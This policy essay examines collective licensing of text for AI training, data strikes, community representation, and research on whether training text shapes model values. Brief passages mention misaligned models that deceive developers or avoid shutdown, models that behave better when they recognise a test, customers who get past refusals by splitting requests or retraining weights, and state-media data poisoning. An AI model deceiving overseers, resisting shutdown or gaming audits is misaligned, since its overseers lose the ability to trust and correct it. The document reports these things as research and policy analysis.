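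Music licensing also offers a precedent for letting members refuse particular uses. BMI, ASCAP's main rival, has a separate licence for political campaigns, and songwriters can withdraw their songs from it. The Rolling Stones used it in 2020 to keep their songs out of Donald Trump's rallies. A society that licenses text for AI training could likewise write a separate licence for developers that supply surveillance agencies and let authors stay out of it. This would be harder to enforce, because the society would have to find out which developers had surveillance contracts, which are less visible than a song played at a rally.

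Individual publishers have negotiated more than money and links with developers. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training licence to a company widely reported to be Microsoft, and each author could decline. The licence barred the model from reproducing more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text. This protects the book's sales but doesn't restrict who uses the model.

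Publishers are now also asking for more information. In October 2026 a coalition called SPUR proposed a standard under which AI companies would track when they retrieve news articles, cite them or use them as evidence (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). The tracking data would help a publisher set a price. It wouldn't reveal that an intelligence agency was using the model unless the agency's queries retrieved the publisher's articles and the developer reported them.

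Most of the full contracts are confidential, so one could contain an unannounced ethical condition on the model's customers. But a publisher that won such a condition would have good reason to announce it, as publishers have done with their links and payments.

### When withholding works

Researchers use "data leverage" to mean the power a group has over a company that needs its data. *Data Leverage* (2020) defines a data strike as people withholding or deleting data so that an organisation has less to train on. How well a strike works depends partly on whether regulations force companies to retrain or delete their models.

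In 2019, Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against systems that recommend films. Large strikes made the recommendations noticeably worse, but small ones did little, because each additional rating improves such a system less than the one before. Vincent and Hecht later simulated people giving their data to a competitor. In some cases, when 20% of users did this, a small competitor got 80% of the way to the performance the original company could reach with everyone's data.

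The cooperative could try the same thing by offering its essays to a developer it trusts. But a developer that releases its weights openly can't stop a surveillance agency from downloading them.

Language models show diminishing returns too. In 2022 a DeepMind team estimated that the part of a model's error due to limited data shrinks with the amount of text, D, roughly as:

error from limited data ∝ D^(−0.28)

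Withdrawing a share s of the text multiplies this part of the error by (1 − s)^(−0.28). The cooperative's 18 million tokens are 0.00012% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, so withdrawing them raises this part of the error by about one part in three million. If authors acting together withdrew a quarter of the corpus, it would rise by about 8%.

Suppose an archive holds 80% of all recordings in a small language. With the same exponent, withdrawing them would raise this part of a speech model's error by 57%. The exponent for speech may well differ, and a model can learn something from related languages, but the archive has leverage that the cooperative lacks.

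| What withholding requires | The cooperative's essays | The speech archive |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | No | Yes |
| Few substitutes | No, many people write essays | Yes, unless speakers post enough audio online |
| Members who hold together | Yes, if they assign their training rights | Only if families and stations with copies also refuse |
| Controlled access | No, the essays are in old crawls | Yes, if the recordings were never online |

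Te Hiku had a weaker position than the archive in this table because OpenAI found other Māori audio on the web. An archive can also lose its scarcity over time, since each recording that speakers post publicly, even to keep the language alive, makes the archive a little easier to replace.

#### Can publishers bargain?

News publishers fall between the essayists and the archive. Advocate General Szpunar wrote in his opinion in *Like Company v. Google* that publishers have "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news.

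Schrepel objects that Szpunar never considered what each side can do if negotiations fail. Google uses the same crawlers for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from the search results that bring it most of its readers. Google can still answer a user's question from another publisher's article. Five competition authorities have examined bargaining between publishers and Google since 2020, and Schrepel criticises Szpunar's opinion for citing none of them.

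His argument is strongest against Google. A publisher can block OpenAI's or Anthropic's training crawler and stay in Google's results, and the licensing deals show that some developers will pay for text. News also goes out of date, so a chatbot needs new articles every day, and competitors can't immediately replace a publisher's exclusive reporting. But those deals mostly went to large publishers, and a small local paper usually has neither the archive nor the lawyers.

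If many small publishers refused together, a developer would have fewer substitutes for their text. The publishers would need legal advice first, because competition law can treat an agreement among competitors to boycott a customer as illegal. The cooperative runs much less of this risk because it has so little market power.

### Who speaks for the group

A developer that agrees terms with a community needs to know that whoever signs can act on its behalf. Te Hiku belongs to five of the many Māori iwi. It can license its own recordings and tools, but it can't consent on behalf of every Māori speaker. Its ban on using its tools to build Māori datasets could also hinder a Māori group that wanted to build a different model.

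Te Whata, a data platform for iwi, requires each iwi to have a named representative. Its *Terms of use* define an Iwi Information Manager, who applies to act for a nominated iwi and accepts the terms. Its operators therefore know whom to deal with, but the iwi may be the wrong level for some decisions, because many obligations to land and knowledge belong to hapū, the smaller kinship groups within an iwi. A hapū may also disagree with the iwi's representative.

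Some legal systems let an organisation license the work of people who never joined it. The licence Denmark approved in December 2025 is an extended collective licence, which by law also covers non-members unless they opt out. This makes licensing much easier for developers, who need only one agreement. But if an author who objects to surveillance misses a notice, the organisation could license her work without any ethical terms.

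Creative Commons left this question largely to each collection. In its first proposal, it made the steward responsible for coordinating with contributors and asked the public, "Whose preferences matter in these decisions?" On a project such as Wikipedia, the people who run the servers, the active editors and the people who wrote older articles could all answer differently.

The cooperative can settle its own disagreements more easily because it knows who wrote each essay. Suppose that 150 of its 200 members want the ethical licence, 30 want no training at all and 20 would let anyone train on their work. If each member has written 60 essays, the 30 can withhold 1,800 from training, the 20 can release 1,200 without conditions, and the cooperative can license the other 9,000 on its terms. Members should also be able to leave after a notice period and take their training rights with them, without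 cancelling permission for copies a developer has already made.

The cooperative loses little when a member dissents, because its essays give it little leverage anyway. In the speech archive, one family could give a developer much of what the others were withholding by selling its own copies. The archive therefore has more reason to bind its members tightly, even though some may be speakers' grandchildren who never agreed to any rules.

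## Testing whether conditions on text change a model's values

A community that has agreed on its terms still has to decide what it wants from a developer. To influence a model's values, it can try to remove its text from the training data, add text that expresses its values, or oblige the developer to train the model towards agreed values. Most instruments only allow it to remove text.

| Instrument | Removing text | Adding text | Setting the values a developer trains towards |
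|---|---|---|---|
| Robots directive, preference signal or registry entry | Yes, if the developer obeys | No | No |
| Rights reservation in the EU | Yes, for commercial training | No | No |
| Public licence with an ethical condition | Yes, if the developer needs the licence and declines it | Permits it | Only if the developer accepts the terms |
| Signed agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A licence can permit a developer to train on an essay but can't make the developer do so. A RAIL does neither, because it restricts people who use a finished model.

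### Experiments that change pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both removing and adding text about AI to see whether it affects how a model behaves. In AI safety research, a misaligned model pursues ends its developers didn't intend, for instance by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

The team compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the corpus, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The team then described thousands of situations to each model and offered it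 an aligned and a misaligned action. Some of these situations had matching synthetic documents and others did not.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

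Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to questions without matching documents. The extra text about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't carry over. However, the model only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation. The synthetic documents also described exactly the behaviour the questions tested, whereas an essay about gardening or grief gives a model much less direct guidance on how an AI should act.

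### How much survives post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers. They then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model with extra text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with extra text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training, so text doesn't always affect a finished model the way its writers expect. Leading developers use much more extensive post-training, including kinds of reinforcement learning that the team didn't test.

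A smaller experiment found that the effect wore off quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh work for a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents about animal welfare, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. On their own test of moral reasoning about animals, the first copy scored 77% and the second 40%. After 5,000 unrelated training examples, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

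The original gap arose partly because the documents gave the first copy about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain why their effect faded while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted. They added documents to a model that had already been post-trained, whereas the other team started with pretraining.

Real training data shows a similar pattern. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, 2025) estimated how often documents in the training data of three open model families supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, then asked the models about the same policies. The stances of the data and the models correlated strongly (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation was present in most models before post-training and persisted after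 it. This doesn't prove that the text caused the models' opinions, but we would expect such a correlation if the experimental results hold for ordinary web text.

Post-training can still move a model a long way when its examples concern the same questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion weights on mixtures of the two groups' answers and calculated:

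agreement with group A = answers matching A ÷ (answers matching A + answers matching B)

If training reproduced the mixture, a group that supplied 30% of the examples would score 0.3. On questions that the training covered, all five training procedures exaggerated the imbalance, so a minority's score usually fell below its share of the examples. Further training on an equal mixture of example answers removed an existing preference, but training on comparisons between answers often didn't, and sometimes needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to do so. *Value Drifts* (2025) offers a partial explanation, reporting that the better and worse answers in preference data often express nearly the same values, so comparing them does little to change the model's values.

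### What a tiny share can do

Synthetic text made up 1% of the training mix in *Alignment Pretraining*. The cooperative would need 59 billion tokens to reach the same share of Olmo 3's training mix, about 3,300 times what its members have written. No experiment here suggests that 12,000 essays scattered through a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would measurably change a model's values.

When text is added during training can partly make up for how little of it there is. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used only about 3 million tokens of documents, a sixth of the cooperative's total, but trained the model on nothing else at that stage. Tice and colleagues also tried adding synthetic text only in the last 1% of pretraining, where it made up half of the data. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model given about ten times as much synthetic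 text throughout.

The developer decides where in training each text goes, so a community that wants influence should ask for its text to go into the final stage of pretraining. It should also write about how AI systems ought to behave. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents about animal welfare alone.

A small group can also produce a large share of the text on one subject or in one language. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in an open training dataset contained writing from Chinese state-coordinated news. The share was up to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text had spread to other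 sites.

The team then trained Llama 2 13B further on articles that the Chinese government had scripted, and gave it standard post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model had seen little Chinese, which probably made it easier to shift. Still, the result is more encouraging for a community with its own language than for 200 people writing in English.

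### Whether opting out weakens a group's voice

When a group withdraws its text, other people's text makes up a larger share of what remains. In an experiment that measured knowledge rather than values, Fan and colleagues found that obeying opt-outs barely reduced their models' general knowledge, but that those models were worse at rejecting false claims written to mislead them. They think the loss of newspaper articles is a likely cause. The opt-outs removed 8% of the tokens, but republished copies survived, so the share of documents containing a long passage from the New York Times fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

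Opt-out rates vary greatly with the kind of site. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news sources' bias and accuracy. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites blocked at least one AI crawler. The rate for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. But when the team sent requests under the name of Anthropic's crawler, about a quarter of the servers in each group refused them, so the difference in actual access may be smaller than the robots.txt files suggest.

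Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar split by politics. They report that 58.0% of politically neutral news outlets barred OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. They also found that in FineWeb, a training dataset built from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025.

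The paper doesn't claim that blocking caused the rise in the partisan share, but a rough calculation suggests that blocking could have caused much of it. In a wider sample of sites, 18.5% of those with balanced audiences blocked the crawler, compared with about 7% of those with strongly partisan audiences. If every site that blocked the crawler disappeared and all sites held the same amount of text, a partisan share of 27.7% would become about 30.4%. However, the paper's discussion section gives much larger increases when comparing different dates, so the size of the rise is also uncertain.

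The two studies show that refusals are uneven and, in one dataset, that partisan text has gained ground. They don't show that this changed any model's values, because neither team trained or tested a model. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also didn't examine training data.

Some publishers are also trying to get their text into training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models rather than human readers. The model's developers filtered their Russian-language data to keep such material out.

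People who prefer absence to use without consent can accept all of this. Medium, a publishing platform, announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers because AI companies had "leached value from writers" (quoted by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti). A writer who agrees can argue that being in a corpus doesn't give them a voice, because the developer decides what the text is for and can train the model to disregard the views in it. Developers can also correct an imbalance by sampling less from partisan sites, without using anyone's work against their will. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also hold developers responsible for rebalancing.

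This reply is convincing for the cooperative. Its essays give it almost no influence over a model, so it loses almost nothing by withholding them. The choice is harder for speakers of a small language. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). That share rises if Uyghur writers withdraw their work, but contributing it may help build a model that is better at reading Uyghur messages for the police.

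### A value term that an auditor could test

The cooperative's licence requires a developer to publish its values, whatever they are. A signed agreement could go further and require a particular value. The most useful one for the cooperative would be a refusal to help with mass surveillance, because an auditor can test a model's answers without seeing the developer's secret contracts. The term might read:

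A contract could require a developer to train each model it releases to refuse requests for help with mass surveillance, as the licence defines it. Before each release, an auditor chosen by both the developer and the licensor would send the model 400 requests the developer has not seen. Half would ask for help with mass surveillance, and half would look similar but be legitimate, such as finding a missing hiker's phone at the family's request. Two people would grade each answer without knowing whose model wrote it, and a third would settle disagreements. The model would pass if it refused at least 190 requests in the first half and helped with at least 180 in the second. If it failed, the developer would have 60 days to correct it and pass a new test. After that, the developer would pay the licensor an agreed sum for each month it offered the model.

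Brazilek and Tidmarsh's test, ANIMA, is a useful precedent. Its original version has 26 questions and scores each answer pass or fail on up to 13 points, such as whether the answer considers the interests of animals that might suffer. A model that refuses to discuss animals scores badly, and control questions check that a model doesn't extend concern to things that plainly can't suffer. The legitimate requests in clause 2 similarly catch a model that refuses everything. But ANIMA uses another AI model as its judge, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh hadn't yet checked that judge against human experts, so a contract with money at stake should use human judges. ANIMA's questions are also public, so a developer could train on them.

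Developers already run comparable tests on their own models. OpenAI reports in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it has used a set of challenging examples to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, its document on how they should behave. In this test, somebody else would choose the questions, and the developer would owe money for failing.

The result would still depend partly on chance. A model that refuses 93% of all such requests would reach 190 out of 200 about one time in six, and one that refuses 97% would fall short about one time in 25. A longer test would make both errors less likely but take more work to grade.

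The parties could also disagree about the questions. A school that scans every pupil's messages for threats of violence is monitoring people it has no individual reason to suspect, but many parents would want the model to help. An agency could avoid a refusal by splitting its work into harmless-looking steps, such as translating a batch of messages and then listing the names in them. A customer with the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than it does with customers. The term therefore covers only how a model answers an agreed set of requests when tested, and most people mean more than that by a model's values.

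### Public input into a model's principles

A value term would give 200 writers influence over a model that millions of other people use. Developers have tried asking a broader public instead. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot by voting on proposals, and let them add their own. The sample roughly matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

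In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the rules with the widest public support and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in its answers and was about as good at language and mathematics. Those rules directly shaped post-training, which the cooperative's essays can't do. It was a research model, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

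OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the document and that the company made changes where they didn't. Anthropic has since held conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and civic leaders, which it hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution. The January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), acknowledges feedback from external reviewers and lists several Claude models among its authors.

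| Process | Who takes part | What changed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | A research model, then one principle for Claude 3 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's survey | Over 1,000 people worldwide | Parts of the Model Spec | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's conversations | People Anthropic invites | No specific change announced | Anthropic |
| The cooperative's value term | 200 writers and a developer that signs | How the model answers surveillance requests | Both parties, with an auditor |

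Critics focus on the last column. California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that Claude's constitution explicitly makes Anthropic the decision-maker, and that such a thorough document can make open questions look settled. Lawfare asks whether outside reviewers will ever have meaningful authority to amend the constitution. The developers can reply that somebody has to reconcile conflicting advice and take responsibility for the result, and that a sample of 1,000 people represents the public far better than a writers' cooperative does.

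The cooperative could combine the two approaches by asking for a procedure instead of a particular value. A developer would agree to ask a randomly chosen public panel about surveillance every two years, publish the panel's recommendation, and either adopt it or explain publicly why not. An auditor could check this from published documents. The developer would have less reason to refuse because it would keep the final decision, and the cooperative would no longer be deciding for everyone else.
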